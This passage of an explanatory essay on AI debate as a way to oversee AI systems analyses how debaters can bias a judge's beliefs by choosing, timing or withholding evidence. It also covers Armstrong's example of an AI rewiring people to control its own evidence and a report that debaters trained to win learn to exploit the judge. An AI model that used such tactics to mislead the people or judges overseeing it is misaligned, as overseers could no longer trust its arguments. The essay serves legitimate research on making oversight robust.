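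If the manager updates correctly, Abe has to keep his evidence vague enough to leave her at 0.80, and his expected payoff is 0.25. If she updates only nine-tenths as far as she should, he can provide better evidence without losing the job to Bob, and his expected payoff rises to 0.30. A debater rewarded only for winning is more like the prosecutor than like Abe.

Uncertainty about how the judge will update also limits the persuader. If the prosecutor fears that the judge's posterior could be wrong by up to 0.05, the safe plan is to aim for a correct posterior of 0.55. The conviction rate then falls from 60 to 55 per cent. An unpredictable judge is therefore somewhat harder to manipulate, although its errors make it less accurate.

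### Persuasion in stages

A debater may also be able to decide when to stop. Azrieli and Das (2025), in *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, study a judge who always moves half the correct distance. As long as it updates only once, no persuader can change its average posterior. Suppose it starts at 0.50, and a persuader who wants a high probability has conclusive evidence about whether the claim is true. If the claim is false, the persuader shows the evidence once, the judge goes to 0.25, and the persuader stops. If the claim is true, the judge goes to 0.75, and the persuader shows conclusive evidence a second time, which takes it to 0.875. The average is now

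1/2 × 0.25 + 1/2 × 0.875 = 0.5625

which is an average shift of +0.06. By continuing to repeat the evidence for true claims, the persuader can raise the average towards 0.625. Azrieli and Das found a more complicated strategy that approaches 0.635, and they prove that no strategy can exceed 0.75.

The persuader gains because after the first round it knows the truth while the judge still has doubts. At 0.75, the judge thinks further evidence might lower its probability, but the persuader knows the evidence will raise it. If the rules required a second round in every case, false claims would end at 0.125 and the average would return to 0.50. A debate with a fixed number of turns would therefore prevent this strategy, unless a debater could use its remaining turns to say nothing of substance.

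A debater can gain even from saying nothing informative. *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (Kobayashi, 2025) considers a prosecutor facing a judge who neglects the base rate at each update. An uninformative first stage moves the judge's belief in guilt closer to 1/2, because the judge discounts the prior and learns nothing to replace it. With α = 1/2, that belief rises from 0.30 to 0.40 before the prosecutor presents any evidence. The prosecutor can then secure convictions in 87 per cent of cases, up from 76 per cent with a single stage.

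Kobayashi proves that, under mild conditions, a persuader neither gains nor loses from the timing of evidence if and only if the judge's updating rule is divisible. The earlier check, in which a judge reads the same facts together and then one at a time, tests for this property. A judge who gives different answers in that check may pass every single-round test and still be open to influence from a debater who controls the timing of evidence.

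### Influencing the source

So far the persuader has chosen which evidence to produce or show, and how often. Armstrong's *Conservation of Expected Ethics isn’t enough* concerns an agent that can influence the source of its own evidence. In the paper's example, an AI system considers two sets of values equally likely to be correct and learns about them by asking people. A conservation rule for its probabilities lets the system look for information but not push the answer in a chosen direction.

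Armstrong lists five things the system could do under this rule. It could decline to ask, ask casually, or ask emphatically. It could also build a robot that randomly rewires people to give one answer or the other, or a robot that finds out what they were going to answer and rewires them to give the opposite. All five leave the average unchanged, but the first robot makes the answers uninformative and the second makes them wrong.

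The same thing could happen to a judge who relies completely on a laboratory to say whether a fire was deliberate. Suppose half of all fires are deliberate and the laboratory is always right. The judge starts with a probability of 1/2 that a fire was deliberate and ends at 0 or 1, equally often. If someone replaces the laboratory's reports with coin flips, or reverses every report, this doesn't change, and the average posterior is still 1/2. Averaging the posteriors separately for deliberate fires and other fires would reveal the interference. Those averages are 1 and 0 with correct reports, 1/2 and 1/2 with random ones, and 0 and 1 with reversed ones.

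Reversing every report leaves the judge's average posterior unchanged only because the two answers are equally likely. If 30 per cent of fires were deliberate and the judge started at 0.30, reversing every report would raise the average to 0.70. A debater who reversed only the reports that hurt its case would also shift the average. A rule that allows only true facts would not stop either kind of interference, because the debater could truthfully tell the judge what the laboratory had reported.

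## Does an opposing debater cancel the effect of selection?

An opposing debater removes most of the average shift that a lone advocate produces in a naive judge, if the two sides have equally strong facts. But the judge still doesn't see the facts that both debaters left out, and a new bias can appear when one side's facts are rarer and stronger than the other's.

### Two debaters and three facts

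The pool again has three facts, and the prior is 1/2. One debater argues for the claim and the other against it, and each shows a fact that supports its own side if there is one. They have to show different facts, so when all three point the same way, one debater must show a fact that hurts its own case. The naive judge treats the two facts as random draws.

| Favourable facts in the pool | How often | The judge sees | Naive judge's posterior | Posterior after all three facts |
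|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/6 | Two favourable | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 1/3 | One of each | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 1/3 | One of each | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 0 | 1/6 | Two unfavourable | 0.20 | 0.11 |

The average posterior is 1/6 × 0.80 + 2/3 × 0.50 + 1/6 × 0.20 = 0.50, so the average shift is zero, compared with +0.11 for the lone advocate. But in two cases out of three the posterior stays at 0.50, when seeing the full pool would have moved it to 0.67 or 0.33. These errors are equal and opposite, so they cancel in the average. A judge who accounted for selection would also stay at 0.50 in these cases, because every mixed pool produces one fact of each kind.

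A larger pool makes this worse. With ten facts, the judge sees one of each kind in 98 per cent of cases and learns almost nothing. Its squared error is about 0.25, the same as if it had ignored the debate. Seeing two random facts would have reduced the error to 0.20, and seeing all ten to 0.10. The judge's posterior averages 0.505 when the claim is true and 0.495 when it is false, while a judge who saw all ten facts would average 0.80 and 0.20.

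The cancellation also depends on symmetry. With three facts and a prior of 1/2, the judge's errors in the two directions balance, but with a prior of 0.30 they don't quite, and the average posterior is 0.294. When both facts shown are favourable, the judge should infer that the third is favourable too and raise its probability to 0.77, but it raises it only to 0.63. When both are unfavourable, it should lower its probability to 0.05 but lowers it only to 0.10.

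Differences in the strength of the facts matter much more. Suppose each fact is favourable with probability 4/5 if the claim is true and 2/5 if it is false. A favourable fact then doubles the odds, while an unfavourable one, which is rarer, divides them by three. With ten facts in the pool, the debaters can show one of each 94 per cent of the time, and the naive judge's probability then falls from 0.50 to 0.40. The judge's average posterior is 0.42, a shift of −0.08. The debater against the claim gains because showing one fact per side hides how rare unfavourable facts are.

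Cao and Sun study this problem for a judge who estimates a number by averaging whatever it is shown. In their example, an observation is 9 one time in five and 4 otherwise, so the true mean is 5. If one debater shows only 9s and the other shows only 4s, in equal numbers, the judge estimates 6.5.

Their remedy is to give every observation a fixed weight before anyone knows what it says, and to cancel the weight if its owner withholds it. Suppose each debater owns half of a large pool. The one who wants a high estimate shows its 9s, which are a fifth of its observations, and its opponent shows its 4s, which are four-fifths. At a candidate estimate c, the upward and downward pulls balance when

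1/5 × (9 − c) = 4/5 × (c − 4)

which gives c = 5, the true mean. If the debaters can transfer the weight of withheld observations to the ones they show, the estimate goes back to 6.5. Equal time for both sides is therefore the wrong rule for this judge. Someone running an AI debate could instead deal the case file out at random, with one slot per fact, and leave a slot empty when its owner withholds the fact.

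Cao and Sun prove that equal weights work in large pools, however skewed the observations are, if both debaters' pools come from the same source. If the sources differ, equal weights can produce a biased estimate. Even when the estimate is right, the judge can't reconstruct what the debaters withheld.

### Feature debate

Kovařík and Carey study when a debate containing only true statements leads to the right answer. In their model, feature debate, the world is a long list of features, each a number between 0 and 1. The answer to the question being debated is a quantity that depends on some of these features, such as the probability of a claim.

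1. Both debaters see the whole list, and each commits to an answer.
2. Chance decides who speaks first. They then take turns until each has revealed N features.
3. The judge updates by Bayes' rule on the revealed features, as though nobody had selected them.
4. Each debater's score is its opponent's distance from the judge's final estimate, minus its own.

If the debaters answer 0.8 and 0.3 and the judge ends at 0.6, the judge is 0.2 away from the first answer and 0.3 away from the second. The first debater therefore scores 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1, and the second scores −0.1. The model leaves out lies, on the grounds that the opponent would point them out and the judge can check one feature.

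Once the answers are fixed, the debater with the higher one tries to raise the judge's estimate and the other tries to lower it. Let L be the final estimate under best play when the upward debater speaks first, and H the estimate when the downward debater does:

L = max min … max min (judge's estimate)

H = min max … min max (judge's estimate)

Each max or min is a choice of the next feature to reveal. Speaking second is never a disadvantage in this model, so L is at most H. Kovařík and Carey prove that the optimal answers are exactly those between L and H. The debate's answer can therefore be wrong by as much as the distance from the truth to L or H, whichever is farther. In the pool with two favourable facts out of three, L and H are both 1/2, so both debaters would answer 1/2 even though the full evidence supports 2/3.

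If the answer depends on at most N features, optimal debaters give the right answer, because either one alone can reveal every relevant feature. With N + 1 relevant features, they are no longer guaranteed to do so. For some questions the worst-case error is then 1, the largest possible, and for others the average error is 1/2.

Kovařík and Carey describe three kinds of question that cause trouble, including unfair questions, which need more evidence on one side than on the other. Suppose the claim is that all eleven doors of the warehouse were locked, and the judge thinks each door equally likely to have been locked or not. If they were all locked, an honest debater with five turns can show five locked doors, while its opponent talks about something else. The judge then gives the claim a probability of 1/64. A selection-aware judge would get this right, since an opponent who knew of an unlocked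 door would have shown it.

In unstable debates, the outcome is uncertain until the end. Suppose the question is whether an odd number of switches were on. A judge that thinks each switch was equally likely to be on or off stays at 1/2 until it has seen every switch. A judge that expects switches to be off may instead swing between being almost sure the number is odd and almost sure it is even. The debaters take turns revealing another switch that was on, and each time the judge concludes that there are almost certainly no more. If it allowed for selection, it would expect the next debater to reveal another.

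The last kind involves distracting evidence. A dishonest debater reveals an unlikely problem that has an equally unlikely solution, such as an expired alarm certificate that the owner had renewed. The honest debater then has to use a turn to explain the renewal. If there are enough distractions, or if one takes several turns to explain, the debate ends before the honest debater has made its case.

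Debate does better when the facts are independent pieces of evidence for or against a claim. Their weights in log-odds then simply add up:

final log-odds = prior log-odds + weight of the N strongest facts for − weight of the N strongest facts against

The order of speaking has no effect, so there is a single optimal answer. Its error depends on how much evidence each side leaves unused. Suppose the prior is 1/2, one fact triples the odds of the claim, three others double them, and a single unfavourable fact divides them by four. With one turn each, the judge ends with a probability of 0.43. The probability rises to 0.60 with two turns each, because the debater against the claim has run out of relevant facts, and to 0.86 with four. A short debate favours the side with the best single fact, even if the other side has far more evidence in total.

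Kovařík and Carey also suggest treating a large advantage from speaking last as a warning sign, which can be checked without knowing the truth. The larger this advantage, the wider the interval between L and H, and at least one optimal answer must be wrong by at least half the interval's width. If a judge ends at 0.35 when one debater speaks last and at 0.65 when the other does, that error is at least 0.15. A debate can give the same result in both orders and still be badly wrong, as when the judge ends at 0.43 instead of 0.86. Real judges may also favour whoever speaks first, which the model doesn't cover.

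### The pixel experiment

Irving and colleagues (2018) tested debate on images of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network trained to recognise a digit from four or six of its bright pixels, drawn at random. The debaters were search programs that could try out moves on the judge. An honest debater argued for the true digit, a liar argued for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing pixels. The judge was naive in the sense used here because it had learned from random pixels but had to interpret chosen ones.

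| Pixels shown | Correct with random pixels | Correct after debate, liar may change its digit | Correct after debate, liar commits to a digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Debate helped even though the judge made no allowance for selection, but making the liar commit in advance produced most of the gain with four pixels and half of it with six. Commitment also came with a smaller advantage for speaking last. With six pixels and no commitment, the honest debater won 81.5 per cent of the time when it spoke last and 67.4 per cent when it spoke first. With commitment, the figures were 90.4 and 87.4 per cent. The version with the larger order effect was also less accurate, which fits the warning sign that Kovařík and Carey later derived.

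Most of the lies that succeeded were about 8s and 9s. The liar could often pass off a 5 as an 8, or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues think this happened because debaters could reveal only bright pixels, so an honest debater couldn't show the judge the blank space where part of an 8 should have been. An opponent can correct a misleading selection only if the rules let it show the correcting fact.

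### Experiments with people and language models

Some experiments use a story that the debaters can read and the judge can't, so the judge depends on the passages they quote. An opponent can show the judge evidence that a lone advocate would hide, but only by picking the right passage. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) sorts the judges' mistakes by cause. With a lone advocate, 52 per cent of mistakes happened because the judge failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest advocate. With two debaters, the honest one could have used the story better in 46 per cent of mistakes, and in 25 per cent the judge had stopped the debate after one round. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) attributes most wrong verdicts in debates to the correct debater's performance, mainly its poor choice of quotations.

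Elasky and colleagues studied tasks in which nothing is hidden. One model proposes a solution to a programming or logic problem and argues for it, and a critic decides whether to agree. A weaker model, the judge, then labels the solution correct or incorrect. Hearing the critic too, rather than the proposer alone, improved the judge's labels for three of the five pairs of models, by 7 to 16 points on a score that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions. It made no difference for the other two pairs.

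In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. The gain came mostly from judges endorsing wrong solutions less often, by 7 to 10 percentage points, while they rejected right ones about as often as before. Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, so a single independent criticism produced most of the gain. With only five pairs, the explanation is still a hypothesis. The critics were also free to agree with the proposer, unlike debaters committed to a side.

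Carro and colleagues asked judges to choose between two statements about an unfamiliar technology and to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. The judges then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each with three turns of up to 100 words, and answered again. Human judges were more accurate after the debate. With only one advocate, their share of correct answers went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, a change small enough to be due to chance.

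The model judges varied widely. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 79.0, which was not statistically significant, and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3 to 47.5. Carro and colleagues also instructed some copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to start from a correct general belief about the topic and others from a false one. The two groups moved in opposite directions, and these changes are not visible in the overall figure.

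| Claude Sonnet 4's starting belief | Correct before debate | Correct after debate | Correct before lone advocate | Correct after lone advocate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 91% | 93% | 92% | 75% |
| False | 13% | 8% | 11% | 21% |

Debate barely changed accuracy across the two groups, from 52 to 51 per cent. But each group moved slightly further towards its starting belief, the pattern that a positive Martingale Score measures. A lone advocate moved both groups away from their starting beliefs. Shown arguments on both sides, these judges may have accepted the ones that fit what they already believed. The shift under debate could also have come from the instruction to adopt a belief, which asked the model to argue from an assigned perspective while remaining open to strong reasons.

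In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) recorded probabilities directly. They gave 192 people four questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of the invented language Lojban. Participants stated a probability for each answer, talked to a language model that they knew was usually right, and then stated a probability again. Half of them first read arguments by the model for both possible answers.

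Reading both arguments reduced the average movement towards the model's own answer from 1.60 to 1.07 in log-odds. Someone starting at a probability of 0.50 would end at 0.74 instead of 0.83. The group who read both sides was more accurate when the model was wrong, but the study found no overall improvement in accuracy. The model was right on three questions out of four, so deferring to it usually gave the right answer, and the participants as a whole did slightly worse than the model alone. An opposing argument made people more cautious about the model's answer, which helps most when the model is unreliable.

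### Which experiments could yield an average shift

| Experiment | Judge's opinion before the arguments | Judge's opinion afterwards | Could it yield an average shift? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irving and colleagues | None recorded | A score for each digit | No |
| Elasky and colleagues | None recorded | Correct or incorrect | No |
| Carro and colleagues | Choice and confidence | Choice and confidence | Yes, if confidence can be turned into probability |
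| Recchia and colleagues | Probability | Probability | Yes |

Neither of the last two studies reports an average shift as defined here, and calculating one would require choosing which of the two statements counts as the claim. The judge's probabilities for the statements add up to 1, so if a coin toss decides, the average will be close to 1/2 before and after the debate, however badly the judge reasons. The experimenter needs to use a rule that could reveal a bias, such as always choosing the statement whose debater spoke last.

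When there is only one advocate, the natural claim to use is the statement it defends. Carro and colleagues had the advocate defend both statements of each pair in separate runs, so judges should give the defended statement an average probability of about 1/2 before the advocate speaks. Any rise above 1/2 afterwards is the advocate's gain.

Another possible label is the statement the judge preferred at first. But Carro and colleagues arranged for about half of their judges to start with a false general belief, and those who read a debate were right only 41 per cent of the time before reading it. Suppose they gave their preferred statement an average probability of 0.70, and that after a debate a judge who updated correctly would give it 0.2 more when it was true than when it was false. The formula for mismatched collections then gives an average shift of (0.41 − 0.70) × 0.2, or about −0.06,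 even with correct updating.

The shift that Recchia and colleagues report is not evidence that participants violated conservation of expected evidence. They stated their priors before they knew the model's answer, so their average probability for that answer started near 1/2. Anyone who then learns the answer of a model that is right three times in four should move towards it. To test for a violation, an experimenter could track the probability of one answer chosen before the conversation.

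Their second study offers a better record. In it, 106 freelancers stated a probability before seeing the model's answer, after reading it, and again after about 20 minutes of online research. By the second statement they knew which answer the model supported, so the change from the second to the third concerns a claim they could identify in advance. Three successive beliefs are also enough to apply Akke and colleagues' noise correction. The freelancers became more confident in the model's answers after their research, even when those answers were wrong. But 75 per cent of the answers were right, so some average rise could be justified, depending on how confident the freelancers were before they began to search.

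### Errors that opposition does not remove

In the symmetric three-fact debate, the judge weighs each fact correctly and is wrong only about how the facts were selected. An opponent can't be relied on to correct a judge who misjudges the strength of a whole type of fact. Suppose the judge thinks each favourable fact triples the odds when it only doubles them. With two random facts from the three-fact pool, the average shift from 1/2 is +0.07. When two opposed debaters choose the facts, it is +0.08, or +0.10 if the pool has ten facts. Each debater shows their best fact, so the judge almost always overrates one of the two.

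Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 analysis by Voudouris and colleagues showing that systematic errors of this sort could let dishonest debaters win, and that diverse juries might reduce the risk. The UK AI Security Institute has also suggested using several judges. Averaging the judges' posteriors helps only to the extent that the judges make different mistakes. If they all overrate the same facts by the same amount, the average is shifted as much as each individual posterior.

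The experiments by Carro and colleagues fit this. When human judges voted after a debate, with more confident votes given more weight, group accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Voting among copies of Claude Sonnet 4 did not significantly improve accuracy, and discussion among them could reduce it. In panels of three copies, the only correct judge gave up the correct view 26 per cent of the time, while the only incorrect judge adopted it just 18 per cent of the time. Discussion did help panels of seven judges drawn from different models, raising their accuracy from 58 to 64 per cent.

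Training debaters to win can make a judge's errors more harmful, because the debaters will learn to find them. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports that the judge's performance stayed stable in its debate training, but concludes that with current models and protocols, debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict what they can do.

### Cross-examination about missing facts

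A debater who suspects that its opponent is hiding something can say so and ask questions. Fluet and Lanzi (2026) model this in *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, using a court whose judge updates by Bayes' rule and knows that both parties select what they disclose. In their numerical example, the claim starts with a probability of 1/2. The evidence is equally likely to be a single piece that points the right way 70 per cent of the time, or that piece plus a second that settles the question. The plaintiff and the defendant each decide how hard to search, and neither can forge evidence. If the plaintiff shows only the weaker piece and the defendant shows nothing, the judge can't tell whether the plaintiff is hiding the decisive one.

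Cross-examination gives the judge a noisy indication of whether the second piece exists, and an honest plaintiff may fail it. Much like Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor, the defendant chooses questions that make the plaintiff fail as often as possible while a failure still carries just enough weight to change the verdict. For given evidence and a given amount of searching, this replaces some wrong verdicts for the plaintiff with equally many for the defendant, so the overall error rate stays the same. But both sides also search less, because the plaintiff wins less often with the evidence it finds and the defendant can rely on questioning instead, and the verdicts get worse as a result.

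Redirect examination lets the plaintiff's own lawyer ask more questions after the defendant's questions. The defendant then has to choose questions that will still help the defense after the plaintiff's lawyer has followed up, and far fewer honest plaintiffs fail.

| Procedure | Plaintiff finds the evidence | Defendant finds the evidence | Honest plaintiff fails | Plaintiff who hid evidence fails | Correct verdicts |
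|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No questioning | 86% | 50% | – | – | 76.8% |
| Cross-examination only | 79% | 31% | 44% | 85% | 73.7% |
| Cross-examination and redirect | 84% | 41% | 5% | 55% | 77.4% |

A judge who saw all the evidence directly would be right 85 per cent of the time, so even the best procedure here recovers little of the accuracy lost to selection. Under a different assumption about what questioning can uncover, the judge is right 76.0 per cent of the time after cross-examination with redirect, which is worse than with no questioning. The judge has correct beliefs about both parties under every procedure, so its average shift in belief is always zero, and every procedure would pass the test of conservation despite the differences in accuracy.

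If the model holds for AI debate, a debater accused of hiding facts should have a chance to answer, and the accusation is worth allowing mainly when one debater has searched material that its opponent has not. If both debaters have the same case file and turns left, either can show what the other left out.
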